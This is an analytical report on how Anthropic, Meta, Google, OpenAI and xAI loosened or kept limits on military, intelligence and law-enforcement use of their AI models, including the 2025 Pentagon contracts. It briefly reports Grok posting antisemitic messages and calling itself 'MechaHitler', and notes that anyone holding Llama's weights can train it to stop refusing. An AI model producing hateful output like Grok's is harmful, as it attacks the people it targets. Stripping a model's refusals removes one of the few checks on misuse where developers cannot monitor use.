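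Anthropic had a strong motive to stress that it cannot reach its product, since this would mean it could not sabotage it. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that its product endangers national security, and had accused it of interfering in how the military used its technology. But if Anthropic is right, it also cannot find out by itself whether an agency has gone beyond foreign intelligence analysis, and has to rely on what the agency or Palantir tells it. Palantir may see more because it hosts the system, but it depends on the same customers for much of its business.

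One commenter made this objection within days of the deal, under a repost of the TechCrunch report on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people follow AI safety closely. The commenter expected that Claude would mostly handle ordinary requests but said Anthropic could not guarantee it, "especially if it's on Amazon hardware that you don't control and can't inspect". The commenter also dismissed ranking agencies by how cooperative they are as lip service until Anthropic had a proven way to do it. Anthropic's court filing later supported the point about inspection.

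A contract term that the public cannot see still has some effect. Government lawyers read contracts, and many officials will avoid a use that a supplier has prohibited in writing. An employee who sees a breach can report it. These protections work best when the prohibited use is easy to recognize, but officials could stretch the category "foreign intelligence analysis" without anyone thinking they had broken a rule.

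### Claude Gov

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for US national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them and that access was limited to people working in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product who said the models could run on top secret systems. Top secret is a step above the accreditation Palantir had used the previous November.

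With Claude Gov, Anthropic changed the model itself, whereas the 2024 exceptions had changed what chosen agencies could do with Claude under their contracts. Anthropic said the Claude Gov models understood intelligence and defence documents better, were more skilled in languages and dialects important to national security, and interpreted cybersecurity data better. It also said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

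The last change makes sense. Developers train public models to be wary of requests that look harmful, and a classified document pasted into an ordinary chat window looks like a leak. But an analyst with a security clearance who pastes the same document into a classified system is doing their job, and a model that refuses to summarize it is no use to the analyst and doesn't protect anyone.

However, refusals are one of the few safeguards that still work where the developer cannot monitor use. If Anthropic has no logs from a classified network and cannot cut off a user there, only the model's training could stop a forbidden request as it comes in. Anthropic did not say that it had weakened Claude's refusals on weapons or domestic surveillance, and training a model to accept secret documents need not affect those refusals. It said the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as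 its other models, but outsiders cannot test them as they can test the public Claude.

The range of uses had grown again. Anthropic suggested "strategic planning and operational support" as well as intelligence analysis and threat assessment. "Operational support" could mean working out fuel supplies for a convoy or choosing the hour of an attack. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement whether it had written new exceptions for this work or believed its general policy already allowed it. Much planning and logistics work needed no exception, because the general policy never barred armies as such.

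Anthropic wrote that by the time it signed its Pentagon contract that July, Claude was part of working systems on classified networks through Palantir, and Claude Gov was running at agencies across the national security community. Anthropic had also expanded access to Claude to more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It expected Claude to help research there in areas including "nuclear deterrence". That phrase can cover much besides weapon design, such as detecting other countries' tests, but it comes close to what Anthropic said it still banned.

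*Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reprints part of the complaint Anthropic filed after refusing in 2026 to drop its remaining limits. Anthropic said in the complaint that the Pentagon had previously agreed not to use Claude for "autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans". Those conditions cover much less than the June 2024 list, which kept the ban on any use of weapons. Anthropic may have named only the limits in dispute, or it may have relaxed the others in unpublished contracts.

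### The FBI, the Secret Service and ICE

Anthropic was less accommodating to the police. In September 2025, two senior Trump administration officials complained to the news outlet Semafor that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic would not make an exception. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Anthropic declined to comment.

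The refusals caused trouble for the contractors because, the officials said, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work, through Amazon's government cloud. Anthropic had also agreed to sell its services to federal agencies for $1, presumably to win long-term customers, but the refusals were annoying some of them.

The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, but the history of the policy counts against this. Anthropic already barred nearly all police uses in September 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and Albergotti noted that the company's position had "long been in effect". Anthropic reworded its law enforcement rules effective 15 September 2025, the same week as the Semafor report, but its *Usage policy update* said the revision did not change what the rules allowed.

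Still, Anthropic had invited the suspicion by granting exceptions. A company that has excused some intelligence agencies from its ban on tracking people can no longer tell the FBI that the ban applies to everyone. It has to explain why one agency deserves an exception and another does not. One principled answer is that a government has far more power over the people it can arrest than over people abroad, so its own residents have more to fear from its surveillance. Critics of foreign intelligence would reply that a government can also bomb people abroad, who cannot vote it out or sue it in their own courts.

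The officials' other complaint, that the policy was vague, is stronger. Albergotti reported that Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context and seemed to read the term broadly. An agency could not be sure in advance whether searching a suspect's public posts counted. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable. That rule is easier for an agency to apply, but it lets whoever grants the authority set the limit.

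Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that careful wording can settle such questions. She told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on how to interpret "illegal surveillance of Americans", though the phrase sounds simple. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked details of American spying programmes in 2013, the US government defended its bulk collection of phone records. A rule that banned only illegal surveillance would have left the company arguing with the government's lawyers about what was legal.

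Albergotti also questioned whether a supplier should have a say in how its product is used. He wrote that an agency that buys Microsoft Office need not worry about whether it is using Excel to keep track of weapons or pencils, and that government contractors generally frown on suppliers who pick and choose. The comparison holds for a customer's need to plan, since an agency that builds a system around Claude and then discovers that half the intended uses are off limits has wasted public money. It holds less well for the product, because Excel stores a list of names that an officer has drawn up, while Claude can read the files and draw up the list itself. An officer would otherwise do that work, and people who do it can refuse some of it.

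Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* more cynically presented the refusals as part of an effort to look like the industry's "Good Guy". Anthropic had recently become the only major AI company to support a California safety bill. Reputation may well have been part of the motive, but turning away federal contractors loses a company money and political goodwill. The officials had no reason to flatter Anthropic, so their complaint is fairly good evidence that it was enforcing its rule on surveillance, at least against customers who asked first.

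### Meta's licence and the Chinese army

Meta's written rule was closer to OpenAI's old ban than to Anthropic's policy. Anyone who downloaded Llama agreed not to use it for activities that risk death or bodily harm, and the licence's list of examples began with "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Like OpenAI's ban, the clause did not make clear whether it covered all military use.

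On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama. Six researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, had described it in a paper that June. They took an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on a small set of about 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions and help process intelligence. The paper did not show that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

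Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also argued that one outdated version of an American model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in its own AI. ChatBIT was a modest research project, so Meta was probably right that it hardly mattered, but this is a weak defence of the licence, which had failed to stop the kind of user Meta said it excluded.

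Three days later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US government agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, as could the companies that supply them. Meta made the same exception for similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta kept the military clause in the licences for later models.

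The Reuters report may have influenced the timing, but Meta had lined up too many partners to have started only three days earlier. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 companies, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. They would build Llama into government software for logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and tracing terrorists' money. Scale AI, best known for preparing training data, had already adapted Llama 3 into a product called Defense Llama, which could help plan military operations and analyse an enemy's vulnerabilities.

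These last two tasks go well beyond the foreign intelligence work Anthropic had described in June. Analyzing an enemy's vulnerabilities is very often the first step in deciding what to attack. The same product would have needed at least a lawyer's opinion under Anthropic's published exceptions.

### Why a licence for downloadable weights is hard to enforce

Meta can enforce the licence on its downloadable weights only if it finds out about a breach. It may never learn who is using the weights, and once a user has copied the files onto their own computers, no prompts or answers pass through Meta's systems. Reuters learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, which an army that wanted to keep such a tool secret would not do.

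Meta would then have limited remedies. It can end a user's licence, which obliges the user to delete the model, but Meta has no way to delete the user's copy. It can also sue in the California courts, as the licence specifies, but a ruling there would pose little threat to a Chinese military institute. Even a user who deleted the original copy could download another from one of the many sites that host Llama.

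The model's safeguards do not help much either, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing requests, much as Scale AI and the makers of ChatBIT used training to add military knowledge.

Meta's best argument for the waiver is that the military clause had only ever restrained people who were willing to obey it. A law-abiding American contractor with lawyers and a reputation to protect would respect the clause, but the Chinese army's researchers did not. While the ban applied to everyone, it mainly held back the contractors of one side. On this view, Meta lost no real protection by exempting allied governments. Clegg also argued that the United States and other democracies had an interest in American open models doing better than Chinese ones.

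The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is a stronger argument against publishing weights than for the waiver. Meta chose to release Llama in a form it could not take back, which gave armies on both sides a tool. The clause also did some good among those who obeyed it, because until November 2024 it gave defence contractors in every country a legal reason not to put Llama into a targeting system. The waiver removed that reason for contractors working for the governments on Meta's list, which include some of the world's most heavily armed.

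### Rules that depend on who is asking

Both companies still restricted military use for most of the world. Their exceptions were in this respect more cautious than OpenAI's edit of January 2024, which changed the rule for every military at once. A company that grants exceptions one by one can start with a narrow task, choose a customer with some legal oversight, and decline to renew the terms if things go badly. Anthropic kept more of this control than Meta, because it selected individual agencies and could withhold newer models from them, while Meta exempted whole governments and could not recall models it had already released.

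The drawback of these exemptions is that the same act is forbidden or allowed depending on who does it. Anthropic's policy forbids a Brazilian police force from using Claude to trace a man's movements through his messages, but an exempt American intelligence agency may be able to use it to trace the same man. He has no say in either case and will probably never know which rule applied. The ban on domestic surveillance would protect an American in his position, at least on paper.

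Anthropic defends the distinction by pointing to the kind of government it serves. When it announced the exceptions, it wrote that responsible use of AI could change how "elected governments serve their constituents and promote peace and security". Its chief executive was later blunter in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". If autocracies will use AI for their armies anyway, a developer that refuses every army leaves democracies worse off without helping the people autocracies threaten. Elections, courts and a free press also give citizens some power to find and stop abuses, more than any usage policy could.

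Critics reply that elections and newspapers are weak checks on secret programmes, as the years before Snowden's leaks showed, and that the exceptions apply mainly to secret work. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection, concluding that, for Anthropic, AI safety meant preventing "unintended harm" rather than all harm. Anthropic would dispute that, since it kept its bans on weapons and domestic surveillance when it could have dropped them. But a model that follows an officer's instructions perfectly can still help the officer do something terrible, and a contract that tailors the limits to the officer's "legal authorities" leaves much of the judgment about what is terrible to the officer's own government.

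## Google removes its list of weapons and surveillance uses, February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted a section of its AI principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The section was a promise about Google's own conduct, so its removal applied to work for any customer in any country. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, had exempted selected governments from rules that they kept for everyone else.

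### The list of 2018

Google published the list in June 2018, days after telling staff that it would let the Project Maven contract lapse. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI of four kinds:

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping someone to do so
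- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies with a purpose that contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The words "principal purpose" mattered most for military work. A missile's guidance system plainly exists to injure people. Software that finds vehicles in drone video is harder to classify, since Google could say that the software's main purpose was to save analysts' time. A general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini has no violent purpose, so Google could sell it to an army without breaking the rule on weapons.

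The rule on surveillance depended on norms that Google did not name. Many governments spy on foreigners, so a company could argue that states accept the practice. A privacy lawyer could cite human rights treaties against it. On the day the list appeared, Kelleher (2018) noted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that it covered "many kinds of weapons and surveillance", rather than all of them. Google also warned on its principles page that "this list may evolve".

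The list did not exclude military customers. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas other than weapons, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. It also promised to consider how easily someone could adapt a product to a harmful use, and whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or custom work. Custom software for an army would therefore get more scrutiny than an off-the-shelf product.

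Even so, the list seems to have cost Google some business. Alex Turner, who worked at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, until 2026, credits the list with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

### The promise to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. TIME reported in August 2024 that the lab's leaders had made Google promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Taken literally, this promise was much broader than Google's list, because it would rule out even an army's payroll software.

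It is less clear how firm the promise was. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a pledge about "military or weapons purposes" and does not mention surveillance. In the interview, Perrigo told Hassabis that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract to this effect, and Hassabis did not dispute it. This is fairly good evidence that some such condition existed. But neither article quotes the agreement, so it is unclear what counted as a military purpose, how long the condition was meant to last, or who could enforce it.

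DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern how their technology was used. According to TIME, the board met only once, and Google's AI principles soon replaced it. In 2021 the leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy from Google. Two years later Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI team. By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling software that included DeepMind's technology to several militaries, including those of the United States and Israel.

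The 2018 list was therefore a new restriction for most of Google, but it was looser than the rule DeepMind's leaders had negotiated. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build artificial general intelligence. Hassabis answered, "No, I don't think so."

### Project Nimbus

The Israeli government buys cloud computing from Google under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. TIME reported in April 2024 that, under this contract, Google had a direct agreement to supply the Israeli military with cloud computing and AI services.

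Google told TIME that Israeli ministries were using its ordinary commercial cloud and had agreed to its terms. It also said the work was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Google ruled out military work connected to weapons or intelligence but did not rule out all military work, so it could still have had a deal with the defence ministry. It also described only what the contract was for, and a customer may use the service for something else.

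DeepMind employees made a similar point in a letter that circulated in May 2024, writing that Google had not denied that its technology enabled violence or unacceptable surveillance. One of them told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody learned anything from it.

The letter linked to press reports alleging that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza. TIME's August report does not establish that Google's services played any part in the alleged surveillance or targeting. Google may not know whether they did. Several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company had limited insight into how governments used its cloud. It might therefore be unable to tell whether a customer had broken its acceptable use policy, which prohibits violence that can cause death or serious harm.

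Google probably did not violate its 2018 list by signing the contract. A cloud service is not a weapon, and its principal purpose is not to injure people, even if the customer is an army at war. The rule on international law also depended on a technology's purpose. Critics could appeal to the ban on "overall harm", but Google itself weighed the harm.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June 2024. She told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, according to notes TIME reviewed. About eight months later, Google deleted its public promises on both subjects.

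### The text of 4 February 2025

Google's *AI Principles* now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The passage closest to the old list commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", meant to align its AI with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. The page still had this wording when ConductAtlas captured it in September 2026.

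| Subject | June 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None with the principal purpose of injuring people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technology with a purpose that contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially exceed risks | Same |
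| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The new text replaces a list of things Google would not build with a description of how it will decide what to build, and almost any product could be approved under it. The old list ruled out the missile guidance system because of its purpose alone. Now Google can count more accurate strikes as a benefit, weigh that against the risks, and go ahead if it finds the balance acceptable.

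In 2018 Google ruled out some products whatever their benefits, and it no longer does. Hassabis nevertheless told Perrigo in April 2025 that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". The principles do still mention international law and human rights, and they have included the test of benefits against risks since 2018.

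Turner argues that such a test isn't a principle. People commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and nobody can violate a promise to decide when the time comes. A defender of the new text could answer that flat bans sometimes give the wrong result. For example, the old list would have forbidden Google to build a better targeting system that might spare civilians. Weighing such cases can work better than a list if the people doing it are well informed and have no stake in the answer. But Google would often lack information about a military customer and would earn money from the contract.

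The new wording on human rights is also much weaker. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called it "an almost meaningless reference". In 2018 Google promised not to build technology whose purpose violated human rights principles, but it now promises procedures that aim to respect them. The new promise also mentions "user goals", and Google does not explain what happens if an army's goals conflict with someone's rights.

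### What an outsider could check

The 2018 list mainly helped outsiders identify blatant breaches. If a newspaper had discovered that Google was building missile guidance systems, readers could have seen that Google had broken its promise without access to its internal papers. Project Nimbus was much harder to judge, because whether it broke the list depended on what the customer did with a general service. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) conceded that it was not clear how far Google had followed the list. But employees had at least been able to cite it when they objected to a project.

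Outsiders can now check that Google has a review process. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes requirements for launching a model or application, a review by executives of the test results and risks, and monitoring after launch. But outsiders can't judge whether Google was right to take a military contract without knowing which benefits and risks the executives considered and how much weight they gave each, and Google has not promised to publish that. The executives also review products before launch, but an army may buy a model long after.

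On 19 February 2025, Democratic senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch sent Pichai seven questions (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked whether Google was developing anything that could count as a weapon, and how exactly it would carry out the oversight and due diligence it had promised.

The process sometimes ends in a refusal. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, but officially cited a lack of "resourcing". This is good evidence that the reviewers can stop a weapons project. It also suggests that their work is hard to follow from outside, since the public learned of the review only because Bloomberg saw the records.

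Turner also points out that Google cannot weigh the benefits and risks of uses it doesn't know about. That became a practical problem in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Fortune (2026) reported.

An article in The Conversation had criticized Google for promising "appropriate" human control in its 2018 principles without explaining who decided what was appropriate. Who decides matters more now that Google has no list of banned uses to fall back on. In August 2026, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose some of its access and independence.

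### Google's reasons

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a post about the company's annual report on AI responsibility. They did not mention that Google had removed the list. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to this post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

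In the post, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had grown from "a niche research topic" into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. That is true, but it is a poor reason to delete the rule on weapons, which had never stopped Google from selling general-purpose technology. The rule applied to products built mainly to hurt people, which are as specialised as they were in 2018. They added that Google would consider whether a job needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology, as it had been promising to do since 2018.

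They also welcomed the common standards that the G7 group of large democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and individual governments had since issued. A company could reasonably retire its own rules once shared ones covered the same uses, but the post did not identify any standard that would stop Google from building a weapon. The European Union's AI Act restricts some kinds of surveillance, including most live facial recognition in public places, but as the NYU center noted, it does not apply to military uses.

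Google's best reason was international competition. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". In his interview with Perrigo, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. Open models such as Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek were nearly as good as the best private ones, and anyone could use them for anything. If an American company withheld its models, its own government would therefore lose more than others would.

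Google could have done the work Hassabis gave as examples without deleting the list. He said Google planned to do custom work in areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and called helping in those areas "a moral duty". The 2018 principles expressly allowed work with the military on cybersecurity, and nothing on the list ruled out defending people against a biological attack. Neither Hassabis nor Manyika gave an example of work that the list had ruled out.

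Critics predicted what Google might do after the change. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher quoted in Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), said Google could now sell products that power mass surveillance, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes" and software that generates targets. A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, thought the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Hassabis and Manyika pointed out that Google's terms for customers still prohibited some uses, though the only example they gave was illegal use.

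Human Rights Watch expected a "race to the bottom" and concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. Amnesty also called for binding rules. A law would partly answer the argument from competition, because it would restrict Google's American rivals as well as Google, but it would not restrict China, which worried Google's executives more.

### Politics or competition

Google made the change 15 days after President Trump took office, and Pichai had attended the inauguration. Trump had quickly revoked President Biden's order requiring AI developers to share some safety test results with the government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, drew attention to this sequence in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). But revoking the order only relieved developers of some duties and did not require Google to abandon its own promise.

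A more telling coincidence is that Google dropped its diversity hiring goals in the same week (Liedtke, *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*, 2025). In an email described in The Nightly's *Google dumps diversity goals*, Fiona Cicconi, the company's chief people officer, told staff that Google was a federal contractor and had to review its programmes in light of recent court decisions and Trump's orders. So Google was openly changing one of its policies to suit the new administration. No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a statement by a group that campaigns against Project Nimbus, called the two decisions "deeply related". But the email is direct evidence only about hiring and merely suggestive about weapons, because Trump's orders on diversity set conditions for contractors and no comparable order told them to build arms.

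The timing of competitors' changes also counts against the idea that Trump caused Google's change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their rules before the 2024 election, while Biden's White House was encouraging national security agencies to use AI. Google had been selling cloud services to the Pentagon for years and would probably have loosened its principles under a President Harris too. The date can be explained by the schedule of Google's annual report on AI responsibility, which was published at the same time. The next edition, Google (2026), also came out in February.

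Kent Walker, by then Google's chief legal officer, defended the decision to staff that month. "A lot has changed since 2018," Walker said, adding that it was good for society that Google had a role in "those conversations" (HR Grapevine (2025)). Google could want that role for patriotic or commercial reasons, whichever party held power. There is little sign that the new administration prompted the deletion, though it may well have made the change easier to announce.

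Competition explains why Google loosened its rule on weapons better than it explains why Google deleted the whole list. Google could have taken on more defence work and still kept its promises on surveillance and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that respect for human rights was one of the values that should guide democracies as they compete. If democracies competed that way, a promise not to build technology whose purpose violates those rights would put Google at little disadvantage, unless it expected a democratic government to ask for such technology.

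## The Pentagon contracts of 2025

Four months after Google deleted its list of banned uses, the Pentagon began awarding large contracts directly to AI developers. OpenAI got the first on 16 June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI got theirs on 14 July. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, for a total of up to $800 million.

All four awards came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the department. CDAO (2025) announced in July that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In an agentic workflow, a model carries out several steps with little supervision, such as searching files, comparing them and drafting a report. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said commercial AI would support the "warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems. The office was also building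 AI models into existing Pentagon software, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left.

At signing, the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the contract's ceiling, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of the department's daily lists of new contracts. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same sum for each of the July awards. The Pentagon expected all four companies to finish in July 2026.

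xAI's name does not appear on the July list. The recipient alongside Anthropic and Google is AIQ Phase LLC. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase*, a page in a commercial database of federal contracts, describes a company founded in Wyoming in May 2024 that registered for federal work two weeks before the award. It does not mention xAI. But the CDAO named xAI as a recipient that same day, so xAI almost certainly took the contract through AIQ Phase.

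The timetable soon slipped, or had always been looser than the Pentagon's lists suggested. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. HigherGov's page on the OpenAI award, *HQ08832590012*, lists an end date of June 2027, a year later than the one set at signing. Breaking Defense (2025) had contrasted the award's short schedule with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread the headline sum over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. That contrast has not held up well, since at the end of March 2026 HigherGov still showed about $2 million committed to OpenAI, and the contract's listed potential value had risen by one dollar. The database could be missing orders that the Pentagon recorded elsewhere, but it shows no sign that OpenAI was getting close to $200 million.

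### How a prototype agreement works

For these contracts, the Pentagon used "other transaction agreements" for prototypes, which are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That regulation supplies most of the terms of an ordinary contract, including how a supplier must account for its costs. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Pentagon uses these agreements to attract companies that find its usual rules too slow or expensive, but GAO warned that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

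Because these agreements start without standard terms, both the developer and the Pentagon can ask for terms on use that a standard contract would not contain. The usual duty to keep working during a dispute presumably applies only if the two sides include it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4022* (2023), a "prototype" includes a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". The term can therefore cover a chatbot that helps clerks process medical paperwork as well as an experimental aircraft.

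Under the same law, a small agreement can lead to a very large order. If the Pentagon chose a company through a competition and the company successfully completed the prototype, officials may give it a production contract without holding another competition, even if the original invitation to bid did not mention the possibility. For an order above $100 million, a senior official must state in writing that this route is essential to critical national security objectives and must notify the defence committees in Congress.

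The shortcut is sensible because a second competition would waste time once a company had built something that worked. But a contest over a $2 million pilot can then decide who gets a much bigger contract. In one example from GAO's report, the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, then scaled it back. The headset had technical problems that caused delays.

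Outsiders would struggle to trace spending from pilot to production. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that the department did not know how many of these agreements had led to production. It tracked later orders placed through the same flexible type of agreement, but not those placed through standard contracts.

### What the money was worth

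In June 2025 OpenAI said its revenue was running at $10 billion a year (China Daily, 2025). The contract's $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, would have added about 1% to that, or 2% if the Pentagon had spent it all in one year. The Pentagon actually committed just under $2 million, which OpenAI was taking in every two hours or less.

The contract was even smaller relative to revenue for Google, whose parent company took in roughly $400 billion in 2025. At $100 million a year, it would be about 0.025% of that. Anthropic said its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025, so the same amount would be about 2% of its revenue. xAI was much smaller. Press reports in mid-2025 put its expected revenue for the year at about $500 million, so the full $100 million a year could have increased its revenue by a fifth.

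These figures are shares of revenue. The companies' profits on the work would be smaller, because a developer has to pay engineers, adapt its models and meet the Pentagon's security requirements. It could easily lose money on a $2 million pilot.

Immediate profit therefore does little to explain why Google, OpenAI or Anthropic signed. It might explain more about xAI's decision, but only if xAI expected to receive much more than the Pentagon had committed.

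The companies' other government deals also suggest that they were not trying to make money on the sales themselves. The GSA (2025), which buys supplies for the rest of the government, announced in August that OpenAI would sell ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each. Google charged $0.47 for Gemini, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*, and xAI charged $0.42 for Grok.

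### What else the companies stood to gain

A company may accept a trivial sum now because it hopes for large orders later. When Google won work modernising the computer systems of the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, Google Cloud wrote that the deal built on "the momentum" of the CDAO award. The small sums are therefore not evidence that the companies acted out of public spirit, because the hope of later orders is also a profit motive.

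Developers that already have engineers with security clearances and government-approved systems have a lasting advantage over newcomers, because they can bid for work on classified networks, which requires both. xAI (2025) promised to provide government customers with cleared engineers and said its models would "soon" be available in classified settings. Kelly (2025) noted in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* that Google already had approval for top secret work on a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection.

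The contracts' effect on political standing is harder to measure. AI developers want the government's goodwill on regulation, and a defence contract helps a company answer the charge that it is unpatriotic. But Anthropic's contract did not protect it from criticism for long. Two months after the award, administration officials were complaining to Semafor about the company's refusals to serve law enforcement contractors.

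Anthropic also presented the contract as a chance to influence how the military uses AI. It planned to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might misuse the technology, and to exchange technical findings with the Pentagon to "accelerate responsible AI adoption". The argument for this is quite strong, because the Pentagon was going to use language models with or without Anthropic, and officials who have never trained one may not know when it is likely to invent an answer. A developer that works with them can warn them directly instead of only appealing in public.

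That kind of influence depends on the customer wanting the advice. The Pentagon had signed four suppliers on nearly identical terms and committed only $2 million to each, so it could do without any one of them. It had good reason to listen when a developer explained where a model was unreliable, but much less reason to let the developer veto a use. Anthropic's contract ended in 2026 after the company insisted on such a veto.

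### xAI had no ban to drop

There is no sign that xAI ever had a rule against military customers. Elon Musk had argued against making "new tools for killing people", but this was not company policy. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported that xAI and its parent SpaceX had entered a secretive contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google withdrew from what appears to be the same contest that month after an ethics review.

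xAI's award makes a useful comparison because its financial terms were the same as the others'. Anthropic had published a detailed ban on weapons work and xAI had not, yet both got the same ceiling and the same sum at signing. In July 2025, at least, the Pentagon did not pay a developer less for having limits. This undercuts the idea that OpenAI and Google had to loosen their rules as far as they did to win this kind of work, although a blanket ban on military use would obviously have ruled it out.

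The award to xAI also drew the most criticism in Congress. On 8 July 2025, six days before the CDAO announced the award, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025).

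Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that September. She quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the office had been considering other companies for months. Until that spring, Musk had been a special government employee leading DOGE, the cost-cutting effort, with access to sensitive contracting data. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time and whether DOGE had reviewed it. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon planned to use Grok, and who would be accountable for any failures.

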